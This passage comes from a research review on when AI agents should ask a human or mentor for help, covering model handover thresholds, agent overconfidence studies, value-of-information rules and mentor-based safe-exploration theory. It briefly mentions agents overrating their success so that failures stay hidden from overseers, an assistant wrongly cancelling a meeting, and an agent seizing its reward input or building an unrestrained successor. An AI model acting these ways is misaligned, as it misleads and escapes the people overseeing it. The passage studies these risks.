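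The estimate starts from the share of similar tasks that the small model gets right. If that is 60%, the odds of success are 1.5 to 1. At each step, the model produces a signal, such as how evenly it spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Past answers, already marked right or wrong, show how common each signal is in successes and in failures. If the current signal is three times as common in failures, the odds fall to 0.5 to 1, which is a 33% chance of success. In symbols:

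log-odds now = log-odds at the start + Σ log(P(signal | success) / P(signal | failure))

This treats the signals as independent of one another, which they are not in real text.

To turn the estimate into a decision, let b be the current chance of success, q the stronger model's chance, L the cost of a wrong answer, γ the cost of handing over, and κ the cost of each of the T − t steps that remain. Handing over costs γ + (1 − q)L on average, and finishing alone costs (T − t)κ + (1 − b)L. Handing over is therefore cheaper when:

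b < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

Shaikh's simulation uses q = 0.9, γ = 0.15, L = 1, κ = 0.002 and 40 steps, which gives a threshold of 0.828 after the first step and 0.75 at the end. The small model starts at 0.60, so it hands over 62% of tasks at the first step. This is too early, because the formula compares handing over now only with finishing alone. It leaves out the option of waiting one more step for better evidence, at a penalty of only 0.002. Working backwards from the last step includes this option, and the threshold then stays between 0.02 and 0.08 for most of the task before jumping to 0.75 at the end.

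| Rule in the simulation | Correct answers | Computing cost per task | Tasks handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 60.1% | 0.080 | 0% |
| Stronger model alone | 90.1% | 0.150 | 100% |
| The formula above | 93.4% | 0.129 | 68% |
| Thresholds worked out backwards | 96.0% | 0.111 | 40% |

The combination beats the stronger model alone, but Shaikh gives this result no weight because the simulation assumes that the stronger model does equally well on easy and hard tasks. A cruder rule, which hands over at the first sufficiently uncertain token, comes close at a slightly higher cost (95.6% at 0.118).

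The test on real models used two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on 257 programming tasks. It used one fixed threshold, so it did not test the backward calculation. The small model solved 62.3% of the tasks and the larger one 80.9%. Together they solved 74.7% when the small model handed over 37% of its tasks, on average 29% of the way through an answer. Deciding only after the small model had finished its answer took 43% more tokens to reach about the same accuracy. The combination produced about as many tokens as the small model alone but used more computation, since each token from the larger model requires more.

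The larger model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the small one failed, so its success rate on the tasks where help mattered was 56%, compared with 81% overall. An agent that uses a teacher's overall success rate in the formula will overestimate how much asking will help. This could also happen when the teacher is a human expert.

### How overconfidence hides failures

*Calibration is* how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose an agent asks a teacher for help if its chance of success is below 75%. Out of 100 tasks, 60 are routine, and it gets 95% of them right on its own. The other 40 are unusual, and it gets 30% of them right on its own. With the teacher's help, it would get 90% right.

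If the agent estimates these chances correctly, it asks about the 40 unusual tasks. It fails 3 routine tasks and 4 unusual ones, 7 in total. If it instead estimates 98% for routine tasks and 80% for unusual ones, both figures are above 75%, so it never asks and fails 31 tasks. The teacher receives no questions and may conclude that the agent is doing well.

This agent still ranks its tasks correctly, so raising the threshold to 90% would bring back the 40 questions. If it estimated 80% for every task, any threshold would make it ask about every task or none. Shaikh simulated a related failure by making some wrong answers produce the same signals as right ones. When 30% of the wrong answers did so, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The model also asked for help in 37% of tasks instead of 47%, although it needed help just as much.

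Real agents have shown poor calibration and poor ranking. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models to judge finished code on 100 software tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted a 73% success rate and achieved 35%, Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% and achieved 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% and achieved 27%. Given a random success and a random failure, the models rated the success higher only 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

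A standard statistical correction almost removed the gap between GPT-5.2-Codex's average confidence and its results. But it cannot improve the ranking, so it would move most estimates close to 35% and do little to identify which tasks need a person. Asking the models to look for bugs before estimating reduced overconfidence in all three. It also seemed to improve the ranking for Gemini and Claude, though 100 tasks were too few to be sure.

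Agreement between the models did not make their predictions reliable. Before the work began, all three made the same prediction about success on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Disagreement among copies of an agent can reveal a gap in its ability only if the copies make different mistakes.

Newer models also misjudge their own performance, to varying degrees. Khaitan, Ortega and Arora (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical problems that it gave at least an even chance of resolving. On the 87 that remained after an audit, it predicted 62% success and achieved 10%. Choosing problems this way favours those the model overrates. Its ranking of the problems was still partly informative. In *AgentTime* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes gave itself scores in the mid-90s for programs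 that scored below 50%, while Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work by more than ten points. A confidence threshold for seeking help that suits one model could therefore make another ask far too rarely or too often.

Small models may be the worst at judging their own abilities, which is a problem for any scheme in which the small model decides when to call the large one. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41. Extra reasoning may not help, since *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that it had almost no effect on calibration, while giving agents more information improved it.

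Another approach is to estimate success from a record of the agent's run instead of the agent's own estimate. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, fit a simple model to features of the whole run, such as how stable the agent's confidence was, and got better estimates than existing methods on eight benchmarks. But an estimate that needs the whole run comes too late to prevent a harmful action. Early estimates are harder. In a small test in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), an untrained agent that succeeded about 20% of the time put its chance of success at exactly 50% at the start of every task. Later estimates can also look better than they are, because failed attempts tend to differ in length from successful ones, so the number of steps alone can help predict the outcome.

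## Deciding when to ask a teacher who is only sometimes there

An agent that estimates its chance of success at 75% still has to decide whether to act or ask the teacher. The decision depends on how much harm a mistake would do, how valuable the teacher's time is and, if the teacher is away, how long a reply will take. Designers often set a confidence threshold, but they can also calculate when the benefit of asking outweighs the delay and the use of the teacher's time.

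### The value of an answer

The simplest rule looks one step ahead. The agent should ask if:

expected loss from acting now − expected loss after an answer > cost of asking

Decision theorists call the left side the *value of information*. The purchasing agent's best guess at its deadline, ten days, leads to a wrong order 5 times in 18. If a wrong order costs the firm $900 on average, acting on the guess has an expected loss of 5/18 × $900 = $250. A correct answer reduces this to zero, so the agent should ask unless the interruption costs more than $250. If old records had made the agent 99% sure of the deadline, the expected loss would be $9, and a question that takes $20 of the manager's time would not be worth sending.

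An uncertain agent should ask only if the answer could change what it does. Suppose the supplier that delivers in 4 days is also the cheapest. The agent is still unsure of the deadline, but it would place the same order whatever the deadline is, so it gains nothing by asking.

The concept of the value of information dates from the 1960s. Horvitz applied similar reasoning in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) to LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email program. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability p that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar without asking. The value of each choice depends on whether the user wants help. Suppose opening the calendar is worth 1 if the user wants it and 0 otherwise, doing nothing is worth the reverse, and asking is worth 0.8 either way. On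 average, opening the calendar is then worth p and doing nothing is worth 1 − p, so asking is best when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. If asking is worth only 0.6 because the user is concentrating on something else, the range shrinks to between 0.4 and 0.6. Horvitz also found that people spend longer on long messages before they want help with scheduling, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with those messages.

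In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model calculates whether a question is worth asking. The model lists what the user might want, gives each possibility a probability, and drafts several questions, each with a fixed set of answers. For each possible answer, it re-estimates the probabilities and works out how much better its best action would be. If the gain from the most valuable question outweighs the burden of asking it, the model asks it and repeats the process.

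Whether to ask depends as much on the stakes as on the model's uncertainty. In one pair of tasks, a correct guess was worth 1 for identifying an animal and 10 for diagnosing a disease. A question that raises the chance of a correct guess by ten percentage points is worth 0.1 in the first task and 1 in the second. If asking carries a penalty of 0.5, the model should ask only in the disease task, whereas a fixed confidence threshold would treat the two tasks alike. The method matched or beat the best alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, even though Dong and colleagues had tuned those alternatives by hand. It still depends on how accurate the model's own probabilities are.

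### When no reply comes

The one-step rule assumes that the teacher answers immediately. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes problems that arose when users of the Electric Elves did not. These software assistants rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and found speakers for a research group at the University of Southern California. In an early version, each assistant learned which decisions to leave to its user, then waited as long as the user took to answer. During these delays, colleagues turned up to meetings and wasted time waiting for the user.

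The researchers then set a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided alone. When no reply came in time, one assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because it followed a learned rule without accounting for the nuisance.

Scerri and colleagues concluded that, before asking, an agent should plan what it will do if nobody replies. A plan might be "ask, wait five minutes, then decide alone", or it might include postponing a meeting once, by long enough for the user to respond. For each time a reply might arrive, the agent takes the quality of the resulting decision and subtracts the loss from waiting until then. The plan's value is the average of these results, weighted by how likely each time is.

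Suppose the user's decision is worth 10, the assistant's own is worth 6, and keeping everyone waiting for five minutes reduces the value of either decision by 1. For simplicity, the calculation subtracts the full 1 even if the user replies early. If there is a 50% chance of a reply within five minutes, the first plan is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5 = 7, which is better than the 6 from deciding now. If the chance is 20%, the plan is worth only 5.8, so the assistant should decide at once. Assistants that planned this way ran around the clock for several months and made thousands of these decisions, which Scerri and colleagues judged consistently sensible.

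### Search, work or ask

An agent does not have to sit idle until the reply comes. In the model that Wang and colleagues built, it can look for the answer itself or get on with the rest of the job. The model uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Chance that the records contain the missing information |
| α | Chance that one search finds it, if it is there |
| k | Number of searches that have failed so far |
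| a | Chance that the person is available in any one period |
| w | Cost of each period in which the task is unfinished |
| c | Cost of one search |
| κ | Cost of sending a question, which interrupts the person |
| η | Cost of the person's time in answering it |

At the start of each period, the agent decides whether to send its question, without knowing whether the person is there. If the person is available, they can answer one waiting question. In the same period, the agent can do one search or one unit of *independent work*, which does not need the missing information, such as adding shipping charges to prices. The question stays open until the person answers it or the agent finds the information and withdraws it. The task is complete once the agent has the information and has finished its work. The aim is to minimize the expected total cost.

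Each failed search makes it more likely that the information is not in the records. After k failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is:

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

The numerator is the chance that the information is there, the first k searches miss it, and the next one finds it. The denominator is the chance that the first k searches fail, whether or not the information is there. With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. This falls to 21% after one failure, 14% after two, 8% after three and 4% after four.

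Suppose the agent has finished its other work and sent its question, but the person is away. It should search again, instead of just waiting, if:

q(k)(η + w/a) > c

A successful search saves the cost of the answer, η, and the cost of the rest of the wait. The wait lasts 1/a periods on average, and each period costs w. With w = η = 1 and c = 0.1, the number of searches depends on availability as follows. Wang and colleagues give the result for a = 0.5, and the other two follow from their formula.

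| Availability, a | Average wait | Saving from a success | Lowest q(k) worth a search | Agent stops after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 periods | 2.1 | 4.7% | 4 failures |
| 0.5 | 2 periods | 3 | 3.3% | 5 failures |
| 0.1 | 10 periods | 11 | 0.9% | 7 failures |

The wait is nine times as long in the last row as in the first, but it justifies only three more searches. By that point, each failure roughly halves the chance that the next search will succeed.

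The agent decides separately when to send the question, and the best time depends on κ, the penalty for sending it. With a = 0.5, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits if κ is 1.5 or less. It should ask after one failed search if κ is 3, after three if κ is 8, and after six if κ is 60. When κ is very large, the agent searches more times before asking than it would while waiting for a reply, because finding the information first also avoids the penalty.

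### More work, earlier questions

Wang and colleagues show that an agent often should not put off its question, even when it has plenty of other work to do. In their simplest example, one search settles whether the records contain the information (α = 1). There is an even chance that they do, and an even chance that the person is available in each period. A search costs 0.1, and each of the other costs (w, κ and η) is 1.

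An agent with no other work should search first. The period and the search together carry a penalty of 1.1. If the search fails, asking adds 1, the answer adds 1 and an average wait of two periods adds 2, so the expected total penalty is 1.1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.1. Asking at once and searching only if the person turns out to be away has an expected penalty of 3.3.

Asking at once becomes the better plan when the agent also has one unit of work to do. If the agent searches first and succeeds, it needs another period for the work. If the search fails, it can do the work while it waits for the answer. The work therefore adds half a period on average, which raises the cost from 3.1 to 3.6. If the agent asks at once, it can work while the person answers. The work then takes an extra period only if the person is away and the search succeeds, which happens one time in four, so the cost rises from 3.3 to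 3.55. Switching from searching first to asking at once raises the chance that the person has to answer from 0.50 to 0.75.

In this example, the extra work raises the expected number of human answers only if the chance that the records hold the information is between 42% and 52.5%. The effect is much more common when agents can search repeatedly. Wang and colleagues found that another unit of work had this effect in at least 88% of the repeated-search settings they examined.

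The argument depends on the work being independent of the answer, and an agent can be wrong about that. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from agents' instructions and supplied it later, at a fixed point in each run. In one set of tasks that required software tools, when the missing information left the goal unclear, agents that never received it succeeded at least once in three attempts in 40% of cases. The figure rose to 78% when agents received the information a tenth of the way through the run, but only to 44% when they received it halfway through. Agents that received it at 70% or later did no better than those that never did.

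Missing inputs, such as which data source to use, were less urgent. The success rate was 33% without the information, 46% when it arrived a tenth of the way through, and 36% when it arrived halfway through. These figures come from only 18 and 28 combinations of task and model, and the models date from late 2025. On a set of coding tasks, information about the goal still helped when it arrived nine-tenths of the way through, with a success rate of 71% compared with 46% without it. Asking about the goal before doing much work is safer, because almost everything the agent does may depend on it.

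### Questions the agent can take back

Some software treats a question as a handover, so the agent cannot continue searching once it has asked. If the agent in the example above has one unit of work, the total for asking at once is then 4, made up of 1 for sending the question, 1 for the answer and 2 for the wait, during which it does the work. The total for searching first is 3.6, so the agent does that instead.

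If the agent can keep searching after asking and withdraw its question, asking at once becomes the best plan, with a cost of 3.55. The total cost falls, but the chance that the person has to answer rises from 0.50 to 0.75. On average, finishing sooner reduces the cost by 0.75 and making fewer searches reduces it by 0.05, while sending more questions adds 0.50 and answering them adds 0.25.

The net saving is only 0.05, and it depends on the price the designer puts on the person's time. If an answer cost 1.2 instead of 1, the two plans would cost the same. A designer who sets this price too low will get an agent that bothers people too often while appearing to save money.

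Withdrawal was more valuable when agents could search repeatedly. It lowered the total cost in every single-task setting, by 1.9% to 6.6% on average, and also increased the number of answers in 19% to 40% of settings. Wang and colleagues conclude that how rarely an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it uses people's attention.

### Several agents, one teacher

When several agents work for the same person, the others have to wait while that person answers one of them. Robot companies already face this problem, because their remote operators look after whole fleets. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) gave every robot a priority score and sent the next free operator to the robot with the highest one. Their own scoring rule puts robots that are already stuck first, then robots that are unsure what to do, then robots that are likely to get stuck.

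Early in training, the rule leaves robots stuck because freeing them teaches them nothing, while an operator who controls a working robot produces examples for the policy that the whole fleet shares. Hoque and colleagues measured the *return on human effort*, which is the fleet's total reward divided by the human time spent helping it, adjusted for the numbers of people and robots. With 100 simulated robots, their rule's return on human effort was up to 8.8 times that of the rules they compared it with.

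A separate score for each task cannot always put the tasks in the right order, however. Wang and colleagues prove this with three tasks that differ in urgency and in how likely the agent is to find the answer itself:

| Task | Cost of each period's delay | Chance that the records hold the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

The person is always available and answers one question per period. Sending a question costs 0.05, and so does answering it. The agents have no other work. An agent can check whether the records contain its answer at a cost of 0.01.

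Suppose there are only two tasks, A and B. The person should answer A first because that gives the lower expected total cost. If the person answers A while B's agent searches, the first period adds 5 for delay and 0.11 in fees. B's search fails nine times in ten, and finishing B then adds 1.1, so the expected total is 5.11 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 6.10. If the person answers B while A's agent searches, the first period adds the same 5.11. A's search fails one time in four, and finishing A then adds 4.1, so the expected total is 5.11 + 0.25 × 4.1 = 6.135.

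Adding C raises the cost of the first period to 5.61, whoever gets the first answer. If the person answers A first, there is a 90% chance that B and C both still need the person, which costs 2.2, and a 10% chance that only C does, which costs 0.6. The expected total is 5.61 + 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 7.65. If the person answers B first, there is a 75% chance that only C still needs the person, which costs 0.6, and a 25% chance that A and C both do, which costs 5.2. The expected total is then 5.61 + 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 5.2 = 7.36, so the person should now answer B first.

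A and B are the same as before, but A's agent will probably find its own answer, and the person can then help C one period sooner. A score based only on each task's own features would rank A and B in the same order both times, so it would be wrong in one of the two cases.

A third task rarely reverses the order of the other two. When Wang and colleagues drew thousands of random sets of three tasks, it did so in 2.0% of the sets and changed the best decision in only 0.8%. So a simple score can still work well in practice.

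### Pricing the teacher's attention

The number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of tasks, so a computer can find the best plan exactly only when there are few of them. Wang and colleagues approximate it by solving every task alone and every pair of tasks together. Let V_i be the lowest expected cost of task i if it had a person to itself, and V_ij the lowest expected cost of tasks i and j if they share one. The price of sharing is then:

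Δ_ij = V_ij − V_i − V_j

Suppose two agents have nothing left to do but wait for answers from the same person, who is available half the time. Each period of delay adds a penalty of 4 for one task and 1 for the other. The person should answer the task with the higher penalty first. The other task then waits two extra periods on average, so sharing the person adds an average penalty of 2.

The *Pairwise Coordination Policy* estimates the future cost of a situation by adding up the V_i of all its tasks and the Δ_ij of all its pairs. In each period, it chooses the plan with the lowest sum of immediate and estimated future cost. The estimate is exact when at most two questions remain open. In the example with A, B and C, it is exact after the first answer, so the policy correctly begins with B. Wang and colleagues also prove that if searching can no longer help and every answer must come from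 the person, the policy costs at most twice the minimum.

It usually does far better than that. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its cost was 0.07% above the minimum on average and 1.87% above at worst. Its cost was 18.2% lower than that of always asking about the most urgent task, 30.6% lower than that of asking in random order, and 28.7% lower than that of searching once before asking.

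Coordination accounts for only a small part of these savings. Wang and colleagues also tested a policy that plans well for each task but ignores that the tasks share a person. The pairwise policy saved just 1.1% compared with this one, so most of the benefit came from weighing search, work and questions properly for each task. Coordination matters more as the number of tasks grows. In separate simulations, the saving over the policy that ignores sharing rose from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

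The experiment with purchasing agents tested the policies on actual documents. Each policy handled ten sets of four orders in each of four conditions. The agents made no mistakes, so average cost differed only because of when they searched and asked, and which agent the scripted manager answered first.

| Manager available | Cost of a search | Pairwise policy | Ignores sharing | Always asks | Searches once, then asks |
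|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| A quarter of periods | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| A quarter of periods | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

The last row shows the effect of sharing most clearly. An agent's first search has a 24% chance of success. With η = 0.5 and w = 1, the search saves an average of 0.24 × (0.5 + 1/0.25) = 1.08 on that agent's own task, which is less than the 1.5 it takes. The policy that ignores sharing therefore never searches, and all four agents queue for a manager who is seldom there. The pairwise policy also counts the time a successful search saves the other three agents. It made 3.6 searches and asked 3.0 questions per set of orders.

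The average saving in that condition was 11.2%, but it varied widely between sets because costs depended mostly on when the manager was available. The model predicts a saving of 9.4%, so the result was probably not due to chance. When the manager was always available and searching was expensive, all the policies except the one that searched first had identical costs. A firm whose managers reply promptly would gain little from this kind of coordination.

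### What the model assumes

These results assume that the agents know p, α and a. A real system would have to estimate them, so Wang and colleagues tested the effect of wrong estimates by halving p or raising it by half, lowering α by a quarter, and moving a up or down by 0.2. On the sets of four tasks in this test, the pairwise policy's average cost was 0.10% above the minimum with correct values and at most 0.74% above it with wrong ones. The worst single case was 10.3% above the minimum and occurred when the policy assumed the person was less available than they were. With that error, the policy that ignores sharing did better on average.

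A single figure for availability can also be misleading. People tend to check in for a while, answer several questions and leave, but the model treats each period as a separate draw, so a person who is there now is no more likely than usual to be there in the next period. If a manager works for two hours and is then away for six, a question sent just before the manager leaves gets a quick answer and one sent just after waits six hours, although the average availability is the same for both. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents should have their questions ready when such a session begins, but their model does not cover this.

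The model also assumes that every answer is correct, whether it comes from the person or from the records, which is often untrue of real teachers. If an answer might be wrong or incomplete, the expected loss after receiving it is no longer zero, so a question is worth less than these formulas imply. An agent that could also guess, which the model does not allow, would have to compare the loss from asking with the loss from redoing the work later. That comparison requires assigning a loss to every mistake, and some mistakes do harm that nobody can quantify or undo.

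## What a mentor changes for an idealised general agent

An agent cannot learn from a mistake that destroys it. To study this problem separately from the limits of present hardware, theorists use an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. It holds many models of the world, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that would follow any series of actions. The agent gives every model a probability and updates it by Bayes' rule, multiplying it by the probability the model gave to what actually happened and then rescaling all the results to add up to 1. For example, two models that start at 50% each move to 90% and 10% if they had given the latest observation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest *value*, the future reward it expects on average across its models, with later rewards counting for less.

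The standard idealised general agent is AIXI, which *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) proposes as the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. Its models are all the environments a computer program could generate. A model's starting probability halves with every extra bit in its program, so AIXI favours simple explanations without ruling out complex ones. No computer can carry out the full calculation, but AIXI is still useful in theory because if even AIXI has a problem, faster hardware will not solve it.

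### Why exploration is dangerous

An agent that plans perfectly can still miss a better reward. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example that amounts to a choice between two buttons. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives nothing until some unknown step, then 1 every time. The agent assigns a 50% chance that the second button never gives a reward and a 25% chance that it does so from the beginning. Each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by a tenth. Trying the second button once at the start is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, which is more than 0.5. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will never give a reward rises to about 99%. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent never tries the button again, even if it would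 give a reward from step 1,000 onwards.

A designer might therefore want an agent that is *asymptotically optimal*. In every computable environment, the value of such an agent's policy approaches the best value still attainable from its current position. This is a weak requirement, because an agent in an inescapable trap meets it automatically.

Cohen and colleagues prove that even this guarantee is dangerous. They require it to hold in every computable environment and assume that the agent's value in the actual environment never approaches the maximum, as it would if the agent could expect nearly perfect rewards forever. They call this assumption "No Heaven". Under these conditions, any event you can name will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event stays accessible if some recognisable situation keeps coming up in which following a particular plan for a fixed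 number of steps would cause the event with more than some fixed probability.

The proof shows that the agent has to try everything. Suppose it tries a plan five times in a situation that keeps coming up, and never again. One of the computable environments is identical to the real one until the sixth try, and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent can't tell from its experience which of the two it is in, and if it were in the second, it would miss that reward forever, which would break the guarantee. It must therefore try a sixth time, and by the same argument a seventh, and so on. If the plan has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving 500 tries is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, and the chance of surviving endless tries is zero.

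The agent avoids destruction only if it reaches a point where nothing it does could destroy it. That would be normal for a chess program, but an advanced agent in the real world that cannot destroy itself must have lost most of its power to act, so Cohen and colleagues call it incapacitated. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal by never trying.

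The theorem shows that no safe agent can be guaranteed to find the best policy in every computable environment by its own exploration. It does not specify how soon the disaster comes, and that might take longer than any real agent will run. The theorem also doesn't apply to AIXI, which may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

A *mentor* is a teacher who, when the agent asks, takes or shows the action for the current situation. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that leaves all its exploration to a mentor. Mentee keeps one set of probabilities for models of the world and another for models of the mentor's policy. When it acts on its own, it takes the action with the highest expected value.

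Mentee is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more from the mentor's next few steps. It measures learning by how far its probabilities would move. If two models are equally likely and following the mentor would settle which is right, the expected gain is 1 bit of information. If one of them already has a probability of 99%, the expected gain is only 0.08 bits. The probability of deferring is:

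P(defer) = Σ over m, Σ over k of 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min(1, (η/m) × G(m, k))

G(m, k) is the information that the agent expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps with the mentor, where k runs from 0 to m − 1. The constant η sets how readily the agent defers. The formula includes every length m because some strategies produce results only after many steps. It uses expectations from k steps ago so that an agent that has begun a useful stretch with the mentor has a good chance of completing it.

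Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability that Mentee defers to its mentor falls to zero and that, in the limit, its policy is at least as valuable as the mentor's. Both theorems assume that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among Mentee's models, that its initial uncertainty is finite, and that it gives little weight to the very distant future.

Mentee's uncertainty is finite, so it has only a finite amount to learn. If it kept deferring to the mentor with more than some fixed probability, it would eventually gain more information than there is. Once it has little left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict the reward from following the mentor, and it would switch to doing so if its own plan yielded less.

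A simplified version of Mentee ran in a 10 × 10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 with a probability of 75%, and a trap gave −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. This was enough for Mentee to collect more reward on average over 20 runs than the mentor or any of three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps.

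However, the theorems do not guarantee that Mentee is safe. It explores only through the mentor, but when it acts on its own, it still takes whatever action looks best on average. If it generalises badly, it can enter a trap while expecting a reward.

### Planning for the worst plausible case

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, deal with this danger by changing how the agent plans. Their agent ranks its models by probability and takes them from the top until their combined probability exceeds a threshold, β. It then chooses the policy whose value is highest in the worst of those models:

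policy = arg max over π, min over the top models ν, of V(π, ν)

Suppose a delivery robot can cross an old bridge or go round. It has three models, which give the two routes the following values.

| Model | Probability | Cross the bridge | Go round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge is sound | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Bridge is sound but slow | 0.10 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Bridge collapses | 0.05 | 0 | 0.6 |

An ordinary Bayesian agent averages over all three models, gets 0.75 for the bridge, and crosses. With β = 0.9, the pessimistic agent needs to consider only the two models in which the bridge is sound, because together they have a probability of 0.95. The worst case for the bridge is 0.7, so it also crosses. With β = 0.97, it must also consider the model in which the bridge collapses. The worst case for the bridge falls to 0, so it goes round.

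A cautious agent like this would learn little on its own, so Cohen and Hutter also give it a mentor. At each step, the agent samples one world model and one mentor model according to their probabilities, and calculates the value of letting that mentor act in that world. It defers to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin between 0 and 2. It also defers whenever its worst-case value is 0, which means that every option could be worthless.

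With β = 0.97, the robot's Y is 0.6. Suppose it assigns a 50% chance to the mentor crossing the bridge. If it draws a mentor who crosses and a sound bridge, X is 0.8, and Z has a 10% chance of being below the difference of 0.2. If it draws the slow bridge instead, that chance is 5%. The overall chance of deferring is 0.5 × (0.85 × 10% + 0.10 × 5%) = 4.5%. If the mentor then crosses safely, the robot can drop the collapse model and cross by itself from then on. If the mentor goes round every time, the robot comes to expect this and stops asking.

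Cohen and Hutter prove three results, again assuming that one of the agent's models is true. First, the agent's policy is at least as valuable as the mentor's in the limit. Second, the probability that the agent queries the mentor falls to zero. Third, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that the mentor has not already caused. Nobody has to describe the event in advance or recognise it as dangerous, but the agent's set of models must include ones that can detect it.

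For any such event E, the agent has a model that matches the true world exactly until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. As long as E has not happened, no observation can count against this model without counting equally against the truth. It therefore never becomes negligible compared with the true model, and if β is high enough it stays in the set that the agent plans for. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most:

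(1 − β) / (c × w)

Here, w is the starting probability of the true model, and c is the starting probability of the "disaster after E" model divided by w. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping this risk below 1% requires a β of at least 0.9999999. An agent with millions of plausible models would start with a far smaller w. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could first act alone for a long time, making the true model much more probable before the agent took over.

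The agent can do better than its mentor. Suppose heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. However high the agent's pessimism β is, it eventually chooses heads more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter expect, based on an informal argument, that even a 99% pessimistic agent would often outperform people, because people miss many patterns that their own observations make 99% certain. They also suggest that pessimism could discourage an agent from taking control of its own reward. The agent might find it plausible that its reward is whatever number someone types at a keyboard, but also that its reward is how satisfied the operators are. If it plans for the worse of these, it has little reason to seize the keyboard.

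### A simpler pessimist with a rate

The pessimistic agent's safety bound covers its whole lifetime, but its results on reward and queries hold only in the limit and don't show how long the agent takes to get there. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) obtains a rate with a simpler design. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models allow for a reward as low as −L. An agent that is used to good rewards therefore has much to lose and little to gain from trying anything new. It plans in the ordinary Bayesian way and hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below. With L = 99, a 2% chance of receiving −99 forever is enough to trigger the handover, even if the agent would otherwise always receive the maximum reward of 1, because 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 99 = −1.

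The agent also hands control to a mentor at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, for periods that slowly lengthen. It can have several mentors. Over the first T steps, the number of steps at which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), so the share of such steps shrinks towards zero.

That can take a long time. In the proof, the mentor takes control for stretches of ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where t is the current step and γ is the discount factor, the fraction of its value a reward keeps for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a stretch at step one million lasts about 230 steps and the agent then acts alone for only about 100, so the mentor is still in control about 70% of the time. Even at step one billion, the mentor is in control about a quarter of the time. Another schedule might need less of the mentor's time, but the theorem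 covers only this one.

The safety guarantee is stronger than the one from 2020. If L is large enough, the agent is certain not to cause a given event before a mentor does, however complex the environment is. But the L required doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that can recognise the event. The proven upper limit on the number of safety handovers grows in proportion to L, so protection against events that only long programs can recognise could require a great deal of the mentor's time.

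Ebtekar and Cohen also acknowledge that the agent treats good and bad novelty alike. If an outcome requires superhuman skill that no mentor has, the agent may be unable to bring it about. The agent might also build a successor without the same restraints, and a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

### Competing with the best policy

The agents described so far aim to do at least as well as a mentor. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) instead compares an agent with the best possible policy. It measures *regret*, the gap between what an agent achieves and what a comparison policy would have achieved.

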